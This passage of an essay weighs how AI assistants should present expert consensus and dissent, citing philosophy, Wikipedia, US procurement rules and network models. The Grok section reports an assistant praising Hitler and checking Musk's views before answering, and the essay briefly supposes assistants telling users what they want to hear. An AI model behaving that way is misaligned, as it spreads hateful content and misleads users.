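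OpenAI later ran its own test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, reported compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. They used 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause, and they warn readers not to take the overall scores too seriously.

A yes-or-no verdict is also a poor way to check proportion. A judge can easily see whether an answer mentions the critics, but needs to know how experts divide to tell whether it gives them too much space. A direct test would need surveys of expert opinion on each question and a measure of how much space each answer gives each side. Researchers have built benchmarks that measure something simpler, whether a view appears at all.

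### Dividing 200 words

Suppose someone asks 200 specialists for the main cause of a disease, and 160 name a faulty gene, 30 a virus and 10 a toxin. A proportional 200-word answer would give the gene 160 words, the virus 30 and the toxin 10.

A user who reads the ten-word sentence "A few researchers blame a toxin, which most colleagues reject" learns that the view exists but none of the reasons for it. Thirty words leave room for some reasoning: "About one in seven blame a virus. They point to its traces in patients' tissue, while the majority reply that the virus could have arrived after the disease had begun." But half of those words give the majority's reply, so an assistant must either leave the minority only 15 words for its own case or make room for 15 more.

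The survey is only one way to measure support. With invented but plausible figures for the same field, the answer changes a great deal depending on what the assistant counts:

| What the assistant counts | Gene | Virus | Toxin | Words for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 160 (80%) | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) | 160, 30, 10 |
| Papers | 1,800 (90%) | 180 (9%) | 20 (1%) | 180, 18, 2 |
| Citations | 57,000 (95%) | 2,700 (4.5%) | 300 (0.5%) | 190, 9, 1 |
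| Independent research groups | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) | 120, 60, 20 |

The majority in this example publishes more papers per person, perhaps because it wins more grants, and its papers mostly cite one another. It also works in large collaborations that share data, so it has fewer independent groups than one would expect from its size. The virus gets 60 words by one count and nine by another, and the toxin gets between one and 20.

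Citations are probably the worst of these measures. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced citations for a different claim about amyloid, that it damages muscle in a disease called inclusion body myositis. Four early papers had data supporting the claim and six had data that weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this early evidence. An assistant that weighed views by citations would have told users that the claim was nearly settled.

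An assistant has to decide who counts as an expert before it can give each view space in proportion to its support. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked more than 3,000 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes, compared with 97% (75 of 77) of those who specialized in climate and published mostly on it. In a 200-word answer, the sceptics would get 36 words by the first figure and about five by the second. The second is the better guide, because those respondents knew the evidence best.

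### When the headcount misleads

Counting experts treats every opinion as equally firm. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts favour the gene but each gives it only a 55% chance of being the main cause, while the other 20 give it 5%. The average probability is then

0.80 × 55% + 0.20 × 5% = 45%.

Four out of five experts choose the gene, but as a group they think it is more likely wrong than right. A 160-word case for the gene would make users much more confident in it than the experts are. Surveys can avoid this by asking experts how confident they are, but most ask only which view they hold.

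Experts may also have copied their opinions from one another, which is the best argument for counting independent groups instead of individual experts. But counting groups would give two small groups with poor methods as much space as two excellent ones. With either count, an assistant still has to assess the quality of the studies, and that means starting to judge the dispute, which the proportional rule was supposed to let it avoid.

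Published statements can also hide disagreement, as the geneticists' 1956 report on radiation did. In it, the geneticists recommended that people's average exposure to man-made radiation stay below 10 roentgens up to the age of 30. Someone who read only the report would have thought support for its reasoning was close to 100%. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian of biology John Beatty describes how members of an expert panel can agree to let a position stand as the group's without each believing it.

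An assistant that relied on official statements would have made the same mistake. It can reduce this risk by checking what individual members published under their own names and looking for surveys that ask experts separately and anonymously. If it finds neither, it should report what the panel recommended without claiming that all the experts agree.

### Who decides which sources are reliable

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, thinks the site has abandoned neutrality. He contrasts the current policy with the wording he drafted in January 2002, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He also objects to the public list that editors keep of outlets they have often argued about, with a verdict on each. They rate *The New York Times* as generally reliable, for example, and advise against using the *Daily Mail* and Breitbart in almost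 all cases. Sanger considers the list a blacklist and has called for Wikipedia to abolish it. He argues that it favours the left, so an article can follow the sources in perfect proportion and still be slanted.

Defenders of the policy reply that editors judge an outlet by its record of accuracy and corrections, and have also rejected left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. They can add that the policy's early text already let editors describe minority views more briefly than popular ones. Without some test of reliability, whoever publishes the most pages would get the most space.

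Some evidence supports Sanger's complaint. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia* (2024) that the news outlets Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal, and that differences in reliability don't explain the lean. This is a serious problem for articles on current politics, where editors rely heavily on newspapers. It matters less for the cause of Alzheimer's disease, where they mostly cite medical journals and reviews. Journals have biases too, but these affect which theories get funding and attention more than they reflect party politics.

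An assistant needs a test of reliability as much as Wikipedia does. Sanger can at least read Wikipedia's list, name the outlets he thinks editors have misjudged, and argue with those editors in public. An assistant's preferences among sources come partly from its training and partly from how its search system ranks results, so a critic has to infer them from its answers.

### Tools that count papers

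Some tools already show how published findings divide. When a user asks a yes-or-no question on Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, its Consensus Meter sorts the findings of the most relevant papers into categories such as yes, no and possibly, then shows the percentage in each. Scite, another research tool, counts how many later papers support or contradict a given one. Both let users quickly see that published findings conflict, which a single confident paragraph can hide.

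Counting papers for and against a claim, which statisticians call vote-counting, can give the wrong answer even if every study is honest. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed why in *Vote-Counting Methods in Research Synthesis* (1980). A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and small studies often have low power. Suppose a drug works, but each of 20 trials has only a 30% chance of showing it. On average, six trials will show a significant effect and 14 will not, so a tally would be 30% yes and 70% no. The chance that most of the 20 trials show the drug works is about 1.7%.

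More trials make a correct majority less likely. With 100 such trials, the chance falls to about one in 100,000, because the share reporting an effect gets closer to 30% as trials accumulate, even though the combined evidence that the drug works is by then very strong.

Vote-counting gives the larger Danish study of vaccines and autism and the 1998 *Lancet* paper on 12 children one vote each, unless the software detects that the *Lancet* paper was retracted. Researchers avoid this problem by using meta-analysis, which combines the effect sizes measured in different studies and gives more weight to precise studies. In the usual method, a study whose margin of error is half as wide counts four times as much.

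Journals also publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which can push a meter the other way, towards yes. The papers may not have tested the question the user asked. For example, few studies directly test whether amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's disease. Software could reasonably file the lecanemab trial under yes, no or possibly, because clearing amyloid slowed decline without stopping it.

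An assistant is better off starting from a recent systematic review, in which researchers searched for all the relevant studies and judged their quality. It can then treat a count of papers as a reason to look for disagreement that the review missed.

### How much space the vaccine claim and amyloid's critics would get

A proportional answer to the question of whether vaccines cause autism is "no", followed by the evidence from large studies. It might include one line on the opposing claim's origin in a retracted paper. It should give the CDC's 2025 page a clause at most, since many other expert bodies contradict it.

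A defender of stating the consensus would give almost the same answer. The two views differ when the user asks a second question. A parent who asks exactly what the believers argue has changed the subject to the claim itself, so on the proportional view, the assistant should describe those arguments fully, along with what researchers found when they tested them.

An answer about amyloid's role in Alzheimer's disease should mostly explain why most researchers think amyloid plays an important early role. Perhaps a quarter of the answer should cover the critics' main objections. An assistant without a good survey of the field should write "most" and "a minority" rather than make up percentages.

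The researchers who think infections set off the disease would get one sentence of about ten words, the same length as the one about the toxin. If they are right, the user will have learned almost nothing about why. The user could ask for their evidence, but they have little reason to after reading that most experts are unconvinced.

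## The case for letting users weigh the dissent themselves

The third view is that an assistant should present the best argument on each side of a dispute, however few people support that side, and let the user decide. For example, it could explain the infection researchers' evidence without waiting for the user to ask. It can still say what most experts think.

Someone who asks whether amyloid causes Alzheimer's may be deciding on treatment for a parent with the disease. Supporters of letting users weigh the dissent think this person should hear the reasons for and against the claim, and that experts make mistakes only their critics will find.

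### Mill's four arguments

The classic case comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). He gives four reasons not to suppress an opinion.

Mill's first reason for not suppressing an opinion is that it may be true. Anyone who suppresses an opinion because they are sure it is false assumes they can't be wrong. Mill thinks we are entitled to act on a belief only because everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. Even Newton's physics, he says, would deserve less confidence if people could not question it. This argument clearly applies to science, but it mainly supports researchers' freedom to publish and to answer one another. A patient who heard the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1985 could not test it.

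Mill's second reason is that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. He thought this was more common than one side being simply right. The dispute over amyloid may be an example, since amyloid may start Alzheimer's while tau or inflammation does most of the damage. But the argument fits the dispute over vaccines and autism poorly. Worried parents are right that vaccines have side effects, such as the occasional seizure from a fever, but the expert consensus already includes those.

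Third, people who never hear a belief challenged don't know why it is true. They also give up such beliefs easily when somebody does attack them. A parent who has only read that vaccines don't cause autism may have no answer when a friend brings up the aluminium in some vaccines.

Mill exempts mathematics from this argument because there is nothing to say on the wrong side. He includes science because the same facts always allow another explanation, and we don't understand our own until we know why the other one fails. In morals and politics, he estimates, answering rival opinions makes up three-quarters of the case for a disputed one. The argument therefore covers technical questions, though with less force than political ones.

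The fourth reason is that an unchallenged belief can turn into a phrase people repeat without acting on it. Mill's main example is Christians who praise poverty but live by the customs of their class. This happens less with technical beliefs, although many people who agree that antibiotics don't kill viruses still ask for them when they have a cold.

Mill wrote that 99 people in 100 are incapable of judging a question that isn't self-evident. He also considered the argument that ordinary people can leave the difficulties to specialists. He replied that the specialists would still need to hear objections in their strongest form, and that they can't unless everyone is free to state them. His reply is a good argument against censorship, but it doesn't show that an assistant has to explain each objection to each user.

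Mill also says we should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, rather than from our own teachers. An assistant can't easily meet this demand because it writes both sides itself. It could come closer by quoting the dissenters and linking to their papers.

### Answers that depend on assumptions

Stirling, who studies science policy, makes a more modern case in *Keep It Complex* (2010). He argues that governments press experts to agree on one answer when the evidence supports several, depending on the assumptions used. He looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many reported tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Taken together, they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

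Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that it sets out several reasonable interpretations and what each one depends on. One of his methods, multicriteria mapping, has each expert score the options on several criteria and say how much each criterion matters. Suppose that power source A scores 80 out of 100 on cost and 40 on safety, while B scores 50 and 65. If cost has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

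A: 80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w

B: 50w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 15w

A wins if w is above about 0.45. Two experts who agree on every score can therefore rank the options differently, and "most experts prefer A" is poor advice for a user who cares mostly about safety.

When Stirling and his colleagues mapped advisers' views on genetically modified crops this way, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" to policy-makers, but the minister, Mo Mowlam, was glad to have the alternatives laid out. Stirling also points to the Bank of England, which reports what individual members of its interest-rate committee recommended and why they differed.

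An assistant asked whether amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's could say that the answer depends on what "main cause" means. If it means whatever starts the inherited form of the disease, the evidence for amyloid is very strong. If it means whatever most directly destroys an old person's memory, tau is a stronger candidate. A user learns more from this than from a count of experts, some of whom may have been answering different questions.

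Stirling accepts that a single estimate of risk can be useful for familiar matters, such as airline safety and the epidemiology of well-known diseases. The question of whether vaccines cause autism is much closer to these than to the energy questions he studied. He was also writing about advice to ministers, who have staff to help them work through it.

### Thinking for yourself

Another argument for this view is that it respects users' ability to judge for themselves. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant urged people to use their own understanding without another's guidance. He complained that people find it too comfortable to let a book think for them or a doctor decide what they eat. An assistant makes this even easier. An assistant that leaves out an argument because the user might find it convincing is managing what the user believes. Doctors, by contrast, are expected to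 tell patients about the alternatives to a treatment, including ones they advise against.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If even physicists have to trust one another, he argued, a layperson who insists on checking everything will end up with worse-supported beliefs.

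Defenders of autonomy can accept this and say that people should at least choose whom to trust. But Goldman's account of the novice suggests that this choice depends more on the experts' track records and interests than on their arguments.

### The US executive order on "woke AI"

Some of these ideas have reached government policy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).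 It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Neither principle requires a model to present both sides of a scientific question. Answering that vaccines don't cause autism complies with the first on any ordinary reading. However, an agency could now argue that reliable information on the subject is contradictory, because the CDC changed its page. The second principle is less neutral than it sounds, because the order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate, among the concepts of the ideology it opposes. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, warned that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

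The wording has changed several times since. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, kept both principles but dropped "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for basic documents about a model and for a way to report violations. They may also ask how the model's standing instructions handle contradictory or ambiguous information. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

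The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI again and left out the exception for judgments that a user asks for. The June draft removed the mention of DEI but was stricter, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). It would require contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft required only "commercial efforts". It also listed ways ideology might enter a system, including through the documents the system retrieves.

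GSA's final clause, mandatory from October 19, is much milder. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this could mean very different things to different people. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20 the Pentagon gave its buyers template contracts and told them that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory.

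### Grok and Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI has come closer than most to building this view into a product. It publishes system prompts for its assistant, Grok, which are standing instructions the model receives before a user's question. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to find diverse sources representing all parties for questions involving current events, subjective claims or statistics. It also told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated".

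Within days, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's instructions for X, but later mainly blamed other instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Users then noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a contested question. xAI responded by telling it to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

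This view recommends looking for sources from all parties, but not assuming that the media are biased, which leads the model to discount some sources before reading them. The instructions also didn't say what makes a claim well substantiated, which is the hardest part of the job.

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, as an alternative to Wikipedia. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two in *What Did Elon Change?* (2025). They found that much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia's text, but articles on elected officials and controversial topics followed it less closely. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which promotes conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

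Musk's supporters could object that Grokipedia was meant to escape Wikipedia's ratings. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also found the same pattern using ratings from outside researchers. A citation count doesn't show how an article used a source, and an article about neo-Nazis might reasonably cite Stormfront. Even so, Grokipedia weakens the case for relaxing the test of reliability. A wider range of sources gives readers better arguments to weigh only if somebody has picked out the good ones.

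### The trouble with doing your own research

The main objection to this view is that laypeople who research a technical question alone often end up further from the truth. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022) that they are more likely to lose knowledge than to gain it. They face the same difficulty as Goldman's novice.

Users may also overrate what they have learned. Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning discuss this danger in "Do Your Own Research" (2022). In an earlier experiment, Carmen Sanchez and Dunning (2018) had volunteers learn to diagnose fictional diseases from patients' symptoms. The volunteers began cautiously, but after a little practice their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy.

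Searching the web can make people more likely to believe false news. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false. In their first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites.

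Raising a doubt also takes fewer words than answering it. "Nobody has tested the whole infant schedule against no vaccines at all" is a twelve-word objection. To answer it, an assistant has to explain why a trial that withheld vaccines from babies would be unethical, how researchers compare children who had more or fewer of them, and what they found. If an objection takes 15 words and a good reply takes 60, an assistant that splits 300 words equally between the sides has room for ten objections but only two full replies. A reader could easily conclude that the other eight objections have no answer.

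Levy thinks people can still understand a scientific subject better by reading about it, if they don't expect to confirm or overturn what the experts say. An assistant could present the arguments for that purpose, but it would then be asking the user to follow the debate rather than decide it.

### What an assistant can add

Supporters reply that a person with an assistant can ask whether anyone has tested a claim, or how a specialist would respond, and get an answer in seconds. This greatly reduces the work of answering a doubt, even if the answer still takes longer to read than the doubt.

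Some evidence supports letting users weigh the dissent themselves. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with the model GPT-4 Turbo. The model responded to the evidence each person gave, and their belief fell by about 20% on average, a drop that lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. Their result shows that an assistant can answer doubts well, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when an assistant makes the best case for both sides.

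The reply also assumes that the assistant can tell a good argument from a bad one, which researchers have begun to test. It further assumes that users will ask the follow-up question and that the assistant won't just give them the answer they seem to want. A user who can't judge the arguments must also rely on the assistant to say which objections hold up. They are then deferring to the assistant instead of the experts, and it is hard to see how that makes them more autonomous. They would gain something if the assistant's explanations taught them enough to check a few points for themselves.

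### Questions of value

The case for presenting several sides is stronger when people disagree about values. Lecanemab slowed decline in its trial, but 12.6% of patients on it had brain swelling, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms from it. Neurologists can tell a patient how likely each outcome is, but they have no special expertise in whether a few more months of independence are worth the risk and the regular infusions. Two well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently.

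The same is true of whether schools should require vaccination. Experts can estimate how many children would catch measles under each policy, but not how much parental freedom a prevented case is worth. On open political questions like this, Mill thought the less popular side deserved extra encouragement, because it represents interests that people are neglecting. That goes further than giving both sides equal space, and much further than giving each side space in proportion to its support.

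Many questions involve both values and facts. An opponent of school vaccine mandates may appeal to parental freedom and also claim that vaccines can cause autism. An assistant should present the first argument at full strength and correct the second. It would mislead the user if it presented the autism claim as a matter of opinion, or support for mandates as a scientific finding.

### Both cases in full

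Asked whether vaccines cause autism, a sensible supporter of this view would still want the assistant to begin with "no", which Mill's first argument allows. The assistant would then give the best case for a link without being asked. Parents often first notice signs of autism at about the age when children get the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, researchers have studied some of the earlier vaccines less, and a large study could miss harm to a small group of vulnerable children. The assistant would reply that signs would often appear at that age anyway, and use the two Danish studies to answer the other points. This answer prepares a parent for an argument with a doubtful friend, but it also introduces other parents to doubts they had never had.

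This view works best on amyloid. The assistant would give each side's evidence in full, explain which meaning of "main cause" it supports, and tell the user why some researchers suspect infections. In *A Natural Experiment on the Effect of Herpes Zoster Vaccination on Dementia* (2025), Markus Eyting and colleagues used a rule in Wales that made people born on or after September 2, 1933 eligible for a shingles vaccine, while people born just before that date never were. Over seven years, getting the vaccine lowered the chance of a dementia diagnosis by about a fifth. The study covered all kinds of dementia, and the vaccine may have helped in some way besides stopping the virus. Still, a user could follow the reasoning in a minute, and an assistant that gave the infection theory only ten words would have had to leave it out.

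## The case for judging diversity across many answers

Stating the consensus, dividing space in proportion and laying out the dissent are rules for writing a single answer. The fourth view is that we should judge all the answers users receive as a whole.

Suppose a million people ask an assistant what causes Alzheimer's disease, and each reads the same accurate 200 words about amyloid. Each answer is reasonable on its own. But the readers include students choosing a thesis topic, officials who fund research and biologists from neighbouring fields. If none of them ever reads that infections might play a role, fewer people will study the idea, and assistants will have less evidence to mention in future answers.

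Something that helps each person can therefore still narrow what a group thinks about. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* describes a study by Gideon Nave, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke in which individuals who used ChatGPT as a research partner came up with stronger ideas, but groups who used it tended to converge on similar ones.

### Criticism between communities

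The philosopher Helen Longino argues that scientific knowledge depends on criticism among people with different assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she starts from the idea that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions, some of which have no evidence of their own. For example, plaques in a patient's brain are evidence that amyloid causes Alzheimer's only if we assume that they aren't the brain's response to something else, such as an infection. Researchers who all make the same assumption seldom notice it, so the challenge often has to come from someone who doesn't share it.

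Longino gives four conditions for this to work. A community needs places where criticism can happen, beliefs that change over time in response, and public standards that critics can appeal to. It also needs "tempered equality of intellectual authority", meaning any perspective may contribute at first, but people can lose their equal standing if they don't engage with criticism. Critics of the amyloid hypothesis meet that last condition because they answer their opponents in journals, while people who keep repeating the 1998 claim about vaccines fail it because they don't address the studies that refuted it.

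An assistant could help a neurologist by showing them an objection from virology, a field they never read. But if the assistant gives neurologists and virologists the same standard account, they have one less way to discover that they disagree.

Miriam Solomon's *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001) focuses more on how a scientific community divides its work than on discussion. When the evidence is inconclusive, clear thinking can show that two theories both deserve study, but not how many people should study each. Training, ambition, loyalty and national rivalry often determine that division. Solomon gives these influences a neutral name, "decision vectors", because they can do good as well as harm.

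Her best example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener had fossil and geological evidence that the continents had moved, but he couldn't convincingly explain what moved them. Geologists who had worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence lay, tended to accept drift, while many others dismissed it. Arthur Holmes, a supporter, argued in a 1944 textbook that convection currents inside the Earth drove the continents. Young British scientists who later helped develop plate tectonics had learned geology from that book.

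Nothing guarantees such a good division of labour. Solomon writes that "there is no invisible hand of reason". She describes how geneticists took many years to absorb Barbara McClintock's work on interactions between genes, partly because institutions, funding and ideology had favoured the other side. She recommends grants, prizes and conferences for neglected approaches. In her terms, an assistant is also a decision vector, and an unusually strong one if it nudges most of the world's students in the same direction.

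Naomi Oreskes, co-author of *Merchants of Doubt*, objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that Solomon praises dissent without considering how it has been used politically against the evidence on tobacco and global warming. *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* argues that judging only how a community distributes its effort doesn't give an adequate account of responsibility for knowledge. Similarly, a company can't excuse an AI assistant's misleading answer by pointing out that other users got better ones.

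### Zollman's model of two treatments

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simple model to study how much researchers should communicate. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

Ten hypothetical doctors know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better. Those above 50% give it to their next 1,000 patients, and the rest prescribe the old one. The doctors then look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, update their confidence, and choose again.

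If *s* of *n* patients on the new drug recover, Bayes's rule tells a doctor to multiply the odds that it is the better drug by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2*s* − *n*).

Suppose a doctor is 53% confident that the new drug is better, and only 480 of the 1,000 patients recover. That result multiplies the odds by 0.85 and lowers the doctor's confidence to 49%, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. The new drug really is better, but a result at least this bad still turns up about one time in ten.

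One doctor's bad luck does little damage if others keep testing. But every colleague who sees that batch and was less than 54% confident will also give up, unless other results offset it. If all ten give up, they are stuck with the old drug. They already know how well it works, so they learn nothing from prescribing it, and nobody is collecting evidence on the new one.

Zollman compared several networks, including a complete network, where every doctor sees everyone's results, and a ring, where each doctor sees only those of two neighbours. The complete network reached agreement sooner, but the ring settled on the better drug more often, because an unlucky batch of results reached only a few doctors and the others kept testing.

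He thinks something similar happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the ulcer bacterium well. Most researchers trusted this large and careful study and abandoned the bacterial theory for decades. If fewer of them had heard about it, more might have kept looking for bacteria.

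### When sparse communication helps

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that the ring's advantage easily disappears. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it was gone by 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring chose correctly 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network 20.

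Sparse communication therefore helps only when researchers are few, their samples are small and the options are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other ways to prevent a premature choice. Researchers can stubbornly keep testing an unpopular theory, or the field can raise its standards of evidence. Neither requires anyone to ignore good data. They also cite a version of the model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants only want to win others over to their view. Well-connected groups did better in that version, so a field facing a tobacco company's scientists should share more.

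Reviewing this research in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters for hard problems but not for easy ones. Several experiments in which people searched for good solutions support the models' finding that limiting information can sometimes help a group by making its members try different things. He warns that maintaining diversity also delays agreement and can polarize a community.

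By this standard, the cause of Alzheimer's is a hard problem because trials are slow and expensive, and the effects found so far are small. It is much easier to find out whether vaccines cause autism, since researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of children at a time.

The model also describes people who produce evidence, and most of an assistant's users don't. A parent who hears only one theory of autism isn't abandoning a line of research. The lesson applies mainly to answers that reach scientists, students and funders. It gives an assistant a reason to keep telling them about promising work that few people are doing, but no reason to hide results from them.

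Zollman's review describes another way sensible people can go wrong together, one closer to what happens when an assistant gives only a conclusion. Several people each secretly draw three marbles from a bag, then take turns announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You go fourth and have drawn two blues and a red, but the three people before you all said red. It is reasonable for you to say red too, and for everyone after you to do the same, even though the bag may be mostly blue. If everyone had shown their marbles instead, the group could have used all the evidence.

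### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens when AI makes some knowledge easier to get than the rest. Peterson represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something the traditional way, learn it through AI or not learn it at all. Traditional learning gives them a random sample from the whole curve. Learning through AI is easier, but in his main version it samples only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the curve.

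The 100 most recent samples form a second curve, for public knowledge. Peterson measures its distance from the truth with a formula that gives 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx.

The closer someone's sample brings public knowledge to the truth, the more they earn. If everyone neglects the tails, rare ideas become valuable, so someone may pay extra to find one. But people use recent rounds to estimate the value of each kind of learning, and they adjust slowly. Every ten rounds, a new generation also assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything that can be known, and searches only within it.

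After nine generations, the distance between public beliefs and the truth was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional learning and 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth. With AI at half price, the distance was 0.40.

These numbers depend heavily on Peterson's assumptions. When AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, the effect was minimal. When people learned faster which source was worth more, they offset part of the price difference. Without new generations, the tails got thinner but the loss didn't keep growing, so there was no collapse. Nobody knows which of these settings best matches a real assistant, and he calls the curve a metaphor.

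He also assumes that every rare idea is part of the truth. That makes sense for endangered languages or unusual medicinal plants. But his curve leaves out false claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, so his model can't show whether an assistant would do any good by mentioning them more often.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have since modelled a related danger, summarized in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). In their model, people who learn for their own purposes also add to what everyone knows. If AI gives them less reason to learn, that shared knowledge can gradually disappear. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that the result depends on how much people cut back their efforts, which the economists didn't measure, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge itself, which is getting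 harder to defend.

A loop can also form through search. In a simulation, Graphite, a company that advises businesses on being visible in AI search, turned models' answers into articles and gave them back to the models as sources. Axios reports that the models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, and its simulation doesn't show that this is happening on the real web. Filtering out AI-written pages wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people can repeat a model's recommendations in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them without its help.

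### Training groups of models on one another's output

If a few models write much of what later models learn from, having more kinds of model might help. Hodel and West (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They took a fixed amount of text from Wikipedia and either trained one model on all of it or divided it among two, four or sixteen models. All the models started as identical copies and differed only because they learned from different parts of the text.

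Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its own part. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled all the models' output, divided it equally again and trained the models on it. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured after each one how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text they hadn't trained on.

The single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of sixteen started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. With a larger model, the best number rose from four to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original text in each round helped, especially for the single model, but the best number of models still rose with more rounds.

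Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from text much like its own, while another model's output may contain something new to it. Another part is the amount of training text rather than diversity, since each model in a large group trains on less of the recycled text, so poor text does it less harm. Hodel and West checked the amount of text separately and concluded that it couldn't fully explain the difference.

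The experiment used versions of GPT-2 and OPT with 124 to 355 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. It measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, and a model could get better at that while losing every minority theory of Alzheimer's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that differences between models can slow their decline when they learn from one another, but only indirect evidence about which ideas survive.

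To count how many different models a group really contains, Hodel and West borrow a formula from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ *w* ln *w*),

where *w* is each model's share. Four equally common models count as four. With half of all prompts going to ChatGPT and 30% to Gemini, Comscore's seven assistants would count as only about 3.9, even if the other five split the remainder evenly, and as fewer still if some of them give much the same answers.

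### One person still reads one answer

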